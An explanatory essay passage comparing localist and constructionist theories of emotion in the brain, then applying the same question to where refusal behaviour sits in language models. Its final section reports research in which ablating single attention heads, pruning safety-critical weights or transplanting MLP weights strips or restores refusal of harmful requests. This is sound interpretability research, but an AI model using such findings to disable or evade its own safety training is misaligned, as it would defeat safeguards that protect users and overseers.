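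The dispute is still open. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (2025) describes locationism and psychological construction as the two main schools of thought about emotion in the brain.

### Pleasure and displeasure

Even if fear and anger have no centers, the simpler difference between feeling good and feeling bad might. Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues, in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (2016), tested this with a much larger collection: 397 studies, 914 contrasts and 6,827 participants. They compared three hypotheses:

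- Bipolarity: a single system represents both, and its activity rises or falls steadily as feelings go from unpleasant to pleasant.
- Bivalence: pleasant and unpleasant feelings depend on two separate systems.
- Affective workspace: the same set of regions serves both, in combinations that change from one occasion to the next.

"The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect" found little evidence for bipolarity (one brain system that spans positive and negative feeling) or bivalence (a separate system for each). The results supported a flexible workspace that handles both, made up largely of regions the 2012 analysis had linked to core affect. This makes it hard for locationists to argue instead that the brain has one place for good feelings and another for bad ones, at least at the scale a scanner can measure.

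Animal studies do find a difference between pleasant and unpleasant at a smaller scale. Some cells in the monkey amygdala fire more for stimuli associated with juice, and others fire more for stimuli associated with an unpleasant puff of air. In some experiments, juice also made the second group fire less. Pooled human scans did not reveal separate places for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, even though individual cells can respond differently to the two, and the same could be true of fear and anger.

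Lindquist and colleagues answer that many cells change their role with the situation. Some cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex respond equally to pleasant and unpleasant stimuli. In rats, disrupting one part of the nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in motivation, produced approach behavior in safe surroundings and defensive behavior in threatening ones. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, a single smell neuron can direct the worm toward or away from an odor, depending on the other chemicals present. These findings show that not all cells have a fixed preference, but they don't rule out fixed preferences in the cells where researchers have recorded them.

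### Eight predictions in one experiment

Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues (2022), in *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*, designed an experiment to compare the theories directly, whereas a meta-analysis has to combine experiments designed for other purposes. They recruited 37 people and asked each to choose two angry, two sad, two happy and two neutral memories. In the scanner, a single word reminded the volunteers of each memory, and they closed their eyes and tried to relive it for about a minute. Between memories, they did a demanding visual task to clear away any lingering emotion.

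Before analyzing the scans, the researchers wrote down eight predictions. Six came from basic emotion theory and two from psychological construction.

| Prediction | Theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each emotion activates its own structures more than other emotions do | Basic emotions | Not found |
| Two memories of one emotion activate the same structures | Basic emotions | Happiness only, mostly outside the regions linked to emotion |
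| Patterns of activity are more alike for two memories of one emotion than for memories of different emotions, relative to neutral memories | Basic emotions | Not found |
| The same emotion activates the same structures in different people | Basic emotions | Fewer than 20% of people overlapped anywhere |
| Patterns in different people are more alike for the same emotion than for different ones | Basic emotions | Found for happiness and for all emotions combined, not for sadness, and only partly for anger |
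| Different emotions activate overlapping regions | Construction | Found across much of the brain |
| People with strong activity in a region for one emotion also have strong activity there for others | Construction | Found across much of the brain |
| Patterns are more alike for two memories of one emotion than for memories of different emotions, relative to baseline activity | Basic emotions | Anger only |

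Gündem and colleagues conclude that the results favor construction, but their test was harder for basic emotion theory to pass. For every emotion, volunteers lay still with their eyes closed and relived a memory, which would have activated many of the same regions even if each emotion also had a center. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the overlap, and that a volunteer who felt two emotions during one memory would have biased the results toward construction.

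Most of this experiment's evidence against basic emotions comes from effects that did not appear. With about 36 usable volunteers and two memories per emotion, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. It also didn't include fear or disgust, the emotions with the best evidence from patients. One of the researchers, Barrett, developed the version of construction being tested. Patterns in different people were somewhat more alike for the same emotion, which supports basic emotions but is evidence about patterns rather than centers.

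### What pooled scans can miss

The main reason to doubt that scans can rule out emotion centers is their low resolution. The 2012 researchers counted any peak within 10 millimeters of a voxel. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 4.2 cubic centimeters and, at 16,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, contains about 67 million neurons. Neighboring regions are also hard to separate at this scale. One cluster for perceiving disgust covered parts of both the right insula and the right orbitofrontal cortex, which locationists assign to different emotions. Scans are also slow, so they may merge stages of an emotion that pass within a second.

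Lindquist and colleagues accept that smaller circuits might be specialized, but they doubt it. Even in the primary visual cortex, one of the most specialized parts of the brain, the same neurons take part in different groups with different functions. This makes strict specificity less likely but doesn't rule it out.

They have a better reply to the animal experiments. They agree that mammals have dedicated circuits for freezing, attacking and being startled, but deny that these are circuits for emotions. A rat in danger may freeze, run away or kick its bedding toward the threat, and these actions depend on different circuits. "Which one is the fear network?" they ask. If researchers choose the freezing circuit, they have to say that a fleeing rat isn't afraid. If they count all the circuits, "fear" no longer refers to any particular mechanism. This is a good argument against equating an emotion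 with one behavior, but a small group of neurons could still be active in all these cases and trigger whichever action suits the situation.

Several scientists raised related objections in commentaries published with the paper. Fausto Caruana and Vittorio Gallese criticized the researchers for considering only imaging, which can't show what a region causes. In their own experiments on monkeys, electrical stimulation at the front of the insula made the animals grimace in disgust and refuse food. Stimulation farther back made them smack their lips, a friendly gesture. This is causal evidence that parts of the insula do different things, and Caruana and Gallese doubt that a purely constructionist account can explain it. A constructionist could answer that grimacing, like freezing, is a behavior and not an emotion.

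Ross Buck called the locationism tested in the 2012 analysis by Lindquist and colleagues a "straw man", arguing that nobody believes each emotion sits in one isolated region. He considered the results compatible with Panksepp's networks. Lindquist and colleagues explain that they tested single regions because most imaging researchers had done so, and they confirm in the supplement that they did not test networks. They do offer some indirect evidence against emotion networks. When people rest in a scanner, activity rises and falls together in certain sets of regions, which seem to reflect lasting connections. Researchers have found such networks for attention and memory, but none that match fear or anger.

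Katherine Button and two colleagues objected to the mixture of tasks. They argued that recognizing fear in a face is an inherited skill that works much the same in everyone, while the experience of fear varies greatly from person to person. The separate analyses of feeling and perceiving partly answer this objection, but each still combines very different experiences. For instance, the studies of felt disgust included both foul smells and pictures of injuries. If these produce different patterns of activity, pooling them will make disgust look less consistent than either kind is. Constructionists can reply that they expect this variety in an emotion.

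Beatrice de Gelder and Mathieu Vandenbulcke pointed out that the meta-analysis, because it relies on published peaks, depends on the same practice it criticizes: looking for isolated areas of increased activity. A region can be essential to an emotion without producing a peak, for example if its activity changes in timing but not in amount. The meta-analysis uses weighting to reduce the influence of small studies and long lists of peaks, but this can't recover information that the original studies never reported.

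### An uneven contest

Lindquist and colleagues concede that they compared locationism with a theory that makes more flexible predictions, their own theory of psychological construction. Locationism required each emotion to have a brain region that responded to it consistently and specifically, while psychological construction required only that several regions contribute to several emotions, which almost any brain-imaging result would satisfy. The researchers say they chose their methods to test locationism clearly, even though those methods could not test the full scope of their own theory.

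The constructionist model's flexibility is a weakness. Constructionists can say that a region active for many emotions performs a general operation, and that if a region is active mostly for one emotion, that emotion relies heavily on the region's operation. Lindquist and colleagues admit that they have not yet identified the most basic operations, and they propose adding new ones to fit their results. Buck found the nature of the operations unclear, and Button and her colleagues thought that the model lacked predictive value.

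The pooled studies are strong evidence against the claim that the amygdala, orbitofrontal cortex or anterior cingulate, taken as a whole, is the center for a single emotion. They are weaker evidence against a center for disgust in the insula, and they provide little evidence about small groups of neurons. Evidence against emotion centers also does not establish the particular ingredients that constructionists propose, since other general operations might explain the same overlap.

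The 2012 researchers also did not test whether each emotion has its own combination of active regions. They stated in advance that they would count such combinations, if spread widely across the brain, as compatible with psychological construction and not with locationism.

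## The case that emotions are patterns spread across the brain

The 2012 meta-analysis did not rule out that activity across the whole brain takes a recognizable form whenever someone is afraid, even if no single region is specific to fear. Kassam and colleagues raised this possibility in *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* (2013). They thought anger was unlikely to have a single "module" but might have a neural signature, a pattern of activity spread over many areas. Researchers who tested one region at a time could easily have missed such a pattern.

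Ekman and the constructionists had both allowed for such patterns, so finding them would not settle the older dispute. But it would change what it means for an emotion to be located in the brain, because a pattern can be specific to fear even if no single region in it is.

### Information that no single voxel carries

Suppose a researcher scans one person during four episodes of fear and four of anger, and looks at two voxels. The numbers are invented.

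| Episode | Voxel A | Voxel B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Fear 2 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Fear 3 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Fear 4 | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Anger 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Anger 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Anger 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Anger 4 | 9 | 8 | −1 |

The best possible cutoff on voxel A sorts only five of the eight episodes correctly, and voxel B does no better. Subtracting A from B sorts all eight. The two voxels rise and fall together, perhaps because the person is more alert in some episodes than in others. These large shared swings hide a small difference between fear and anger, and subtraction removes them. In distributed coding like this, the information is in the relation between the voxels. A researcher who tested each voxel separately would probably report no peak at either, so a meta-analyst would have no peak to pool.

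Neurons often represent information in combination. *Representation, Pattern Information, and Brain Signatures* (Kragel, Koban and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which most cells responded to mixtures of categories, and in which researchers could still identify the category after leaving out the cells that responded most strongly. When experimenters silenced cells tuned to one direction of eye movement, movements in that direction still occurred but shifted as the combined activity of the remaining cells predicted. Combinations also let a small number of units represent many things. English spells all its words with 26 letters, while one dictionary of Chinese characters has more than 85,000 entries.

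James Haxby and colleagues applied the idea to brain scans in *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex* (2001). Volunteers looked at pictures of faces, houses, cats and objects such as shoes and chairs. The researchers split each person's scans into two halves and checked whether the pattern for shoes, for example, in one half was more similar to the pattern for shoes in the other half than to the patterns for other categories. They could usually identify the category this way, even after removing the voxels that responded most strongly to it. The weaker responses, which a conventional map would have left out, also carried information about what the person was seeing.

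### Training and testing a classifier

Researchers call this approach multivoxel pattern analysis, and they usually carry it out with a classifier. A simple classifier gives each voxel a weight *w*, multiplies it by the voxel's activity *x*, and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

A positive score might mean fear and a negative score anger. In the example above, weights of −1 for voxel A and +1 for voxel B, with *b* at zero, separate the two emotions perfectly. The list of weights is a direction in the space of possible brain activity, much like the directions researchers look for in language models.

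In *Cross-modal decoding of emotional expressions in fMRI*, Wallenwein, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) used this method to tell fear from anger. In the scanner, people made fearful and angry faces, imitated them from photographs, or only watched them. Each condition had 20 trials in five blocks. For each person, the researchers trained a classifier on four blocks (16 trials) and tested it on the fifth (four trials). They repeated this with each block as the test and averaged the results.

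A classifier has to be tested on trials it has not seen. One set of regions in this experiment contained 3,827 voxels. With that many weights and only 16 training trials, a classifier can almost always fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. On new trials, a classifier trained on random labels should be about 50% accurate, the chance level for two equally common categories. Wallenwein and colleagues shuffled the labels many times to find out how far above 50% such classifiers would score by luck.

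The classifiers beat chance when people made or imitated the expressions, but not when they only watched them. A classifier trained on the expressions people made also worked on the ones they imitated. But fearful and angry faces use different muscles, so the classifiers may have detected movement rather than emotion.

The failure for watched faces is also hard to interpret, because a classifier can perform at chance when the scan is too coarse. Discover magazine describes an experiment in which pattern analysis of monkeys' brain scans could not identify which face the animals were looking at, although electrodes in the same part of the brain found neurons that responded selectively to individual faces.

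### Naming the emotion in 148 studies

Classifiers trained on a single experiment may pick up quirks of its pictures or volunteers. Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, looked for patterns that hold across laboratories. They used 148 studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, with 377 activation maps and 2,159 participants. The studies came from the same collection as those in the 2016 meta-analysis of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

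Their model describes how an emotion could produce the peaks that a study reports. Each emotion has a set of population centers, points in the brain where activity tends to appear across studies. The model estimated about 31 of them for happiness and 52 for anger. Each study's own centers scatter around these points, and the reported peaks scatter around the study's centers. From this, the researchers could calculate how probable any set of peaks would be for a given emotion, and then use Bayes' rule to reverse the question:

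P(emotion | peaks) = P(peaks | emotion) × P(emotion) / P(peaks)

They gave all five emotions the same starting probability, so the model's prediction was the emotion that made the observed peaks most probable. To test it, they left out one study at a time, fitted the model to the others, and used it to predict the emotion in the omitted study.

| Emotion | Correctly recognized | Other emotions wrongly given this label | Share of these labels that were correct |
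|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 43% | 1% | 89% |
| Disgust | 76% | 6% | 74% |
| Fear | 86% | 20% | 63% |
| Happiness | 59% | 9% | 62% |
| Sadness | 65% | 6% | 67% |

The average accuracy was 66%, against a chance level of 20%. Two more conventional classifiers reached only 35% and 33% on the same data. The model mislabeled a fifth of the maps for other emotions as fear, so the 86% for fear partly reflects a low threshold for choosing that label. It missed more than half of the anger maps, but the maps it labeled as anger were nearly always anger maps. Wager and colleagues warn against concluding that fear is a more uniform state than anger, and add that researchers evoke fear in a narrow range of ways.

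That narrow range could also have inflated the model's accuracy. About 90% of the fear data came from visual images and 2% from recalled memories, compared with 50% and 23% for sadness, so a model that detected picture viewing could have scored well on fear without detecting any emotion. When the researchers controlled for how each study evoked the emotion, average accuracy fell only to 61%. They also tried predicting the emotion from single features of the method, without brain data, and the best predictor, the type of stimulus, was 32% accurate. Differences in method are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, although several features together might have predicted the emotion better than any one alone.

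The patterns offer little support for the view that each emotion has its own center in the brain. All four proposed emotion centers were likely to be active in each of the five emotions. The researchers also divided the brain into 49 regions and networks, and found that no single network was enough to identify an emotion. Anger and fear looked alike in the cortex, and only activity in the hippocampus, cerebellum and brainstem distinguished them. Happiness and disgust had very similar cortical profiles, although one is pleasant and the other is not. Within the amygdala, the preference for fear was mostly limited to one group of cell clusters, the basolateral complex, which would explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies that treated the amygdala as a unit.

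Wager and colleagues, who included Barrett, concluded that their findings contradict theories of basic emotions. That conclusion is fair for theories in which each emotion has its own separate neurons or circuit, but less so for Ekman's claim that each emotion has a unique pattern, which the model arguably supports. The model used peaks averaged over a group of people to identify which emotion a published study was about, so its accuracy does not measure how well it could identify what one person felt.

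### Classifiers for individual brains

Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar at Duke University used films and instrumental music to evoke contentment, amusement, surprise, fear, anger and sadness. They trained classifiers on individuals' brain scans to distinguish these emotions from each other and from a neutral state. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain* reports that the classifiers' accuracy tracked how people said they felt (average *R*² of 0.57), regardless of how pleasant or arousing the experience was.

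The Duke team then tried the classifiers on people resting in the scanner with nothing to watch. Neuroscience News' *MRI Scanner Sees Emotions Flicker Across an Idle Mind* reports that brain activity in the ten seconds before people rated their mood predicted the rating. This test is valuable because a classifier that had only learned to recognize frightening films would fail it.

In *Discrete neural signatures of basic emotions* (2016), Heini Saarimäki and colleagues directly tested transfer between situations by evoking six emotions with short movies or mental imagery. Classifiers trained on one method worked on the other, and they also worked on people they hadn't been trained on. The regions that contributed most included frontal areas, the strips of cortex for movement and touch, and areas along the midline, but not the amygdala or insula.

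Two years later, the same group extended the method to 14 emotions in *Distributed affective space represents multiple emotion categories* and could reliably classify 12 of them. Some were "non-basic" emotions such as shame and gratitude. If a classifier can also recognize these, its success with fear doesn't show that fear is one of a small set of inherited, basic emotions.

Emotions can also be distinguished by how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. In *Classification of emotion categories based on functional connectivity patterns*, Saarimäki, Glerean and Smirnov (2022) used these patterns to classify emotions. Their accuracy was above chance for every emotion except sadness, though they studied only 16 people.

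Newer work covers more emotions and more people. In *Representational Similarity and Pattern Classification of Fifteen Emotional States* (2025), 136 volunteers watched 150 movie clips and read 150 short scenarios. The researchers could decode all 15 states from brain scans taken during the movies. An abstract on 115 participants, apparently from the same project, reports about 37% accuracy, compared with about 7% for guessing (*Semantic Space Organization of Fifteen Emotional States Decoded from Task fMRI Data*). The scenarios had similar effects on what people reported, but the researchers found the states harder to decode from scans taken during reading. Some of the success with movies may therefore come from how the clips looked and sounded.

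Saarimäki and colleagues (2023) report a gradient in how brain regions respond to emotions. Cortical areas at one end respond in much the same way to every emotion, while subcortical regions at the other have more localized, emotion-specific responses. This finding is more compatible with small specialized circuits than the 2015 model is.

### Signatures or summaries

Researchers who build these classifiers often call the patterns they find signatures or biomarkers. One of the most accurate detects negative emotion in general. Luke Chang and colleagues developed it with 121 people and tested it on 61 more, according to their abstract, which is reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Human Emotion Could be Predicted by Brain Signatures*. It separated strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5% accuracy, and negative emotion from physical pain with 92%.

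Kragel and colleagues would treat a pattern as a marker of a mental event only if it is causally related to the event, detects it with high sensitivity, and is specific to it. Classification accuracy is not evidence of a causal link, and it is evidence of specificity only against the alternatives in the experiment. A classifier that distinguishes fear from five other emotions might also label the brain's response to a difficult sum or a loud noise as fear.

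Elizabeth Clark-Polner, Timothy Johnson and Lisa Feldman Barrett made a more basic objection in their 2016 paper, *Multivoxel pattern analysis does not provide evidence to support the existence of basic emotions*. Johnson and Barrett had worked on the 2015 model. They argued that the pattern a classifier learns is a statistical summary that need not occur in any actual instance of the emotion. On her website, Barrett (2017) gives the example of the average American family, which has 3.14 members although no actual family does. A classifier can label an instance of anger correctly as long as the instance is closer to the summary for anger than to the summary for happiness.

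A hypothetical example makes the argument easy to check. Suppose anger at an insult raises activity in region 1, anger in traffic raises it in region 2, and anger at an injustice raises it in region 3. Each kind of happiness instead lowers activity in one of these regions.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at an insult | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger in traffic | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Anger at an injustice | 0 | 0 | 3 |
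| Average anger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average happiness | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A classifier that assigns each episode to the nearer average gets all of them right. Anger at an insult, for example, is 2.4 units from the average for anger and 4.2 from the average for happiness. But no episode of anger shows the "anger pattern" of moderate activity in all three regions, and no two kinds of anger share an active region. So Clark-Polner and her colleagues are right that accurate classification doesn't prove that episodes of anger have a pattern in common.

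It doesn't prove that they lack one either. If every episode of anger produced activity close to 1 in all three regions, and every episode of happiness close to −1, the averages and the perfect score would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can train the classifier on some kinds of anger and test it on another. In the first case, where anger has no shared pattern, training only on insults, traffic and the corresponding kinds of happiness changes the averages to (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (−1.5, −1.5, 0). Anger at an injustice is equally far from both, so the classifier can only guess. If anger has a shared pattern, the classifier will recognize the new kind as easily as the old ones.

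Saarimäki and colleagues' transfer from movies to imagery is such a test, and it is better evidence for a shared pattern than a high score within one experiment. But the test may not be demanding. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (2020) points out that researchers usually choose films or scenarios that evoke the most typical instances of an emotion and separate the categories as well as possible. A classifier could transfer between two typical kinds of fear and fail on an unusual one, and other work suggests that the patterns that predict fear change with the situation.

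Transfer has also failed in at least one experiment on perceived emotion. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* (2023) found no pattern for a basic emotion that held across faces, voices and bodies. The paper notes that volunteers in two earlier studies had to label the emotions they perceived. Perhaps the common patterns found in those studies reflected the labels.

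Even a pattern that transfers might play no part in producing the emotion. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* argues that the method does not reliably show what information the brain uses or where that information is. A scan can often show an experimenter information that the rest of the brain does not use.

### Emotion words without the emotions

If labels can explain some of the shared patterns, emotion words should produce widespread patterns even in people who feel nothing in particular. Lee and Satpute (2024), in *More than labels*, showed 25 people ten words, including "anger", "guilt", "calm" and "pride", and asked them to rate how pleasant or good each one was. They did not try to evoke the emotions. Each word appeared eight times over two runs. The researchers checked small spheres throughout the brain to see whether a word's pattern in one run was more like its pattern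 in the other run than like the patterns for different words.

It did in many areas, which the researchers divided into 27 regions. In 21 of them, activity for a word in one run predicted activity for that word in the other, even after the researchers controlled for how pleasant the words were and how many letters they had. Standardized coefficients, which measure the strength of this relation, ranged from 0.05 in the right anterior temporal lobe to 0.35 in a visual area on the left. The anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, two of the proposed emotion centers, were near the bottom, at 0.10 and 0.07.

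Lee and Satpute observed that their map closely resembles the maps from studies of felt emotion. They suggest that classifiers in those studies may partly be detecting the concept of the emotion, which people bring to mind as they feel it. Constructionists would welcome this, since they think concepts help create the emotion, but it would be a serious confound for anyone looking for a signature of the feeling itself.

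The experiment doesn't establish how large the confound is. Nobody felt a strong emotion in the scanner, so the researchers could not check whether words and feelings share the same patterns or merely involve the same regions. The high coefficients in visual areas may also just reflect the shapes of the words, since "pride" looks the same every time it appears and controlling for the number of letters doesn't remove that effect. The 2025 study of 15 emotions also counts against the idea that concepts alone explain the decoding, because written scenarios should have brought the concepts to mind about as well as movies did, yet they were harder to decode.

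### No signature for regulating emotions well

Some researchers hope to go beyond identifying emotions and use signatures to measure lasting differences between people, such as how well someone can calm down. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 fMRI datasets with 2,175 participants. In each dataset, people looked at something unpleasant and sometimes tried to reinterpret it to make it less upsetting, a technique called reappraisal. Therapists teach reappraisal, and scans reliably show activity in the prefrontal cortex while people do it.

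The researchers began with three common measures of how good a person is at reappraisal: questionnaires, the drop in negative feeling during the task, and the drop in amygdala activity. If all three reflect the same ability, people who score high on one should score high on the others, but the correlations were close to zero.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in negative feeling and drop in amygdala activity | 0.08 | 1,377 |
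| Questionnaires and drop in negative feeling | 0.05 | 1,397 |
| Questionnaires and drop in amygdala activity | 0.01 | 1,833 |

Only the first was statistically significant, and a single study would need 1,105 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Average activity in the brain networks usually credited with regulating emotion was also nearly uncorrelated with the questionnaire scores and with the drop in negative feeling, with all correlations 0.03 or smaller.

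Distributed patterns did no better when Sicorello and colleagues tested three published signatures in the four largest datasets, with 730 people. The first, which other researchers had trained to detect negative feeling, had the largest response to unpleasant pictures of any signature, at 0.69 standard deviations. But its response rose by another 0.15 when people used reappraisal, although it should have fallen if they felt better. The second, for the act of reappraisal, changed more in response to the unpleasant pictures (−0.41) than to reappraisal (0.30). The third was supposed to predict who is good at reappraisal. None of the three signatures had a correlation above 0.06, in either direction, with the questionnaires or the drop in negative feeling.

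This doesn't refute the classifiers for fear and anger, which distinguish between states, often within one person. The researchers agree that scans can track how a person's feelings change from one trial to the next. Comparing people is harder, partly because some brains respond more than others. In one dataset, people with a strong response in one region tended to have strong responses everywhere, with an average correlation between regions of 0.58. In 18 other studies, of negative emotion, pain and mental control, the average was 0.37. These differences in overall response may come from blood vessels as much as from neurons, and they can hide differences related to reappraisal, much as the shared swings hid the difference between fear and anger in the two-voxel example. Weak prefrontal activity in a patient therefore gives a clinician little reason to conclude that the patient regulates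 emotions badly.

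## The case that safety behavior sits in particular layers, heads or neurons

Researchers can often compare a language model before and after the training that teaches it when to refuse, whereas emotion researchers can't compare a brain with an otherwise identical one that never acquired fear. Developers usually train a model in two stages, first on a huge amount of text, which gives it knowledge and skill, and then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it how to behave, including when to refuse. Developers of open models often release the versions from before and after the second stage. If only the finished model refuses harmful requests, the difference must come from the weights that the second stage changed.

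Localists expect the changes from safety training to be concentrated in a few places, partly because the training seems to change a model so little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues that the training can take a shortcut and alter mainly the first few tokens of a model's answers. Localists also point to how brittle refusal is, since further training on a small set of examples, even harmless ones, can weaken it. Zong and colleagues point out that a small set of crucial weights would explain this.

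Neither reason is conclusive. All of a model's layers affect the first word of an answer, so a change to that word could come from any of them. A slight change spread evenly over all the weights might also be easy to undo. Still, both reasons led researchers to look for parts that are critical to safety, and in 2024 several teams reported finding them.

### Parameters, neurons, layers and heads

According to Zong and colleagues, Boyi Wei and colleagues' *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) separated the weights that matter for safety from those that matter for general usefulness, and found that the safety-critical weights make up about 3% of the model. Safety and usefulness were easier to tell apart in the MLPs than in attention. This is evidence that safety depends on a small fraction of the weights, but 3% of a model with seven billion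 parameters is still about 210 million weights, which could be scattered through every layer.

In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), Jianhui Chen and colleagues looked for safety neurons by running two models on the same prompt, one with safety training and one without. They copied the activations of selected neurons from the safety-trained model into the other one, had that model generate the next token, added the token to the prompt, and repeated this until the answer was complete. This tests whether the copied activations are sufficient for safer behavior, not whether they are necessary.

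In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Shen Li and colleagues proposed that safety behavior sits in a short run of neighboring layers. They compared how a model represents pairs of questions at each layer. According to Gahyun Baek's slides on the paper, a pair of harmless questions and a mixed pair (one harmless, one harmful) are about equally similar in the early layers. In the middle layers, the mixed pair becomes less similar than the harmless pair. Models didn't show this gap before safety training, which suggests that the training created it.

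To find the edges of the region, Li and colleagues amplified a run of layers and counted how often the model refused harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They lengthened the run one layer at a time, assuming that adding a safety layer would increase these mistaken refusals and adding an unrelated layer would dilute the effect. By this measure, the safety layers were 6–12 in Llama-3-8B, 6–14 in Llama-2-7B, 6–11 in Gemma-2B and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. Keeping these layers fixed during later training preserved much more of the models' safety than ordinary fine-tuning. But the method uses excessive caution as a proxy for safety, and the two may not be located in the same layers. Baek also notes that the team tested few models, with a private dataset of only 721 items.

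The boldest claim was about single attention heads. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ablated heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 of them. Ablating most heads made almost no difference. But when they ablated the head that mattered most for each harmful request, the share of requests the model answered rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, a related model, it rose from 27% to 55%. Ablating important heads had little effect on Llama-2's scores on ordinary tests of reading and reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that these heads are mainly responsible for safety.

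Their own comparison of two kinds of ablation makes that conclusion less secure. In one kind, the head could no longer select which words to attend to, but it still added something to the residual stream. In the other, the researchers muted its output. A head whose contribution is necessary for refusal should matter in both cases. For heads selected over a whole set of requests, the first kind of ablation raised the share of harmful requests answered by 68 percentage points on one benchmark and 63 on another. Muting raised it by 2 points and 0. (Muting had more effect, 22 and 30 points, when the researchers selected heads separately for each request.)

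Zhou and colleagues think that the heads extract information about harm from the prompt, and suspect that redundant parts compensate when a head is muted. A head that can't select which words to attend to may instead add a misleading signal that the rest of the model uses. Either way, the experiment shows that interfering with a few heads can disrupt refusal, but not that refusal depends on what those heads normally contribute.

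Zhou and colleagues also replaced the finished model's attention weights with those from before safety training, and the model stayed almost as safe. The heads important for safety in Llama-2-7b-chat overlapped with those in Vicuna, which was trained from the same base model. These heads therefore seem to have acquired most of their role before safety training began.

### Moving refusal from one model to another

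If safety training leaves attention largely unchanged, it must mainly change the MLPs. The weight-transplant experiment by Zong and colleagues tests this directly, using two pairs of models. One pair has the 28-layer Qwen design. Its safety-trained member, RealSafe-R1-7B, was trained on about 15,000 examples, roughly two-thirds of them plainly harmful requests and the rest attempts to get around safeguards. The other pair has the 32-layer Llama design. The researchers describe its safety-trained member as a fine-tuned version of Llama's instruct model, so its weights may reflect general instruction-following training as well as safety training.

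They took harmful requests from three benchmarks and kept only those that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, up to 30 per benchmark. They then copied different sets of weights into the partner and read every answer themselves. For the Qwen pair, they repeated the experiment with 100 new requests filtered the same way. The table shows total refusals across the three benchmarks.

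| Weights copied | Qwen pair, 90 requests | Qwen pair, 100 new requests | Llama pair, 90 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| All MLP weights | 63 | 61 | 42 |
| First half of the layers | 29 | 24 | 30 |
| Second half of the layers | 38 | 44 | 2 |
| Five middle layers | 21 | 8 | 0 |

The MLPs have a large advantage on every benchmark. The figure of 2.7 times comes from the smallest gap, 27 refusals against 10. Part of the advantage may come from size, because the MLPs in these designs hold roughly four to seven times as many weights as attention does. But the result fits the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who did the reverse and removed the trained attention weights from a safe model.

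This doesn't contradict the claim that some attention heads are important for refusal. A transplant shows where safety training changed the model, while an ablation shows which parts refusal uses. A head that learned to detect dangerous words during pretraining could be essential to refusal even if safety training never altered it.

The evidence for layers 8–11 is weaker. These layers won four of the six searches without a tie-break, each by a single refusal. The models answer with some randomness, and a lead of one refusal is well within the variation in another of Zong and colleagues' tests. In three runs on the same 30 harmless prompts, the Qwen hybrid with all its MLP weights copied refused 3, 3 and 6 of them.

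The same group of layers narrowly won all six searches, which is unlikely to be pure luck. If chance alone decided each search, one group would win all six about once in 25,000 tries. But the three searches within a pair use the same weights, so they should agree if one group really is better for that pair. Even if the best groups for the two pairs were unrelated, they would match about one time in eight. The results are therefore fair evidence that each pair has a slightly better group of layers, but weak evidence that layers 8–11 are special in language models generally.

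The coarser transplants also raise doubts about whether layers 8–11 are crucial. These layers lie in the first half of the network in both model pairs. In the Llama pair, transplanting the first half restored nearly all the refusals that either half could. In the Qwen pair, the second half restored more, although it contains none of these layers.

Refusal also depends heavily on how the layers interact. On two of the benchmarks, copying the eight groups of MLP layers in the Llama pair one at a time produced 4 refusals in total, while copying them all together produced 38. If refusal were located in one group, copying that group alone should have produced many of those refusals. Copying more weights did not always increase refusals. On one benchmark, the Qwen hybrid refused 24 of 30 requests with six groups copied and 19 with all seven. Within layers 8–11 of the same pair, copying layer 8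 alone produced more refusals on every benchmark than copying layers 8 and 9 together.

Copying the MLP weights transferred mistaken refusals as well as correct ones. With all of them copied, the Qwen hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 when the attention weights were copied instead. The Llama hybrid refused no harmless prompts on one benchmark, and Zong and colleagues suggest that its safety training transferred more selectively. But only five harmless prompts on that benchmark had passed their filter, and the hybrid refused 3 of 18 on another. At least in the Qwen pair, the MLPs carry both a general tendency to refuse and the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

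Zong and colleagues kept only requests on which the two models in a pair disagreed, so the counts don't show how the hybrids would behave with ordinary users, as they acknowledge. Because safety appears to be concentrated, they recommend that developers try to spread it more redundantly through a network, so that changing a few layers does less damage.

### From detecting harm to refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm and then produce a refusal, and different parts of the model may do these two jobs. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tried to separate those parts in six models with four to eight billion parameters, using 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. For example, one prompt asks how to make a bomb from everyday items, and its partner replaces "bomb" with "model". The researchers then sorted the parts in four steps.

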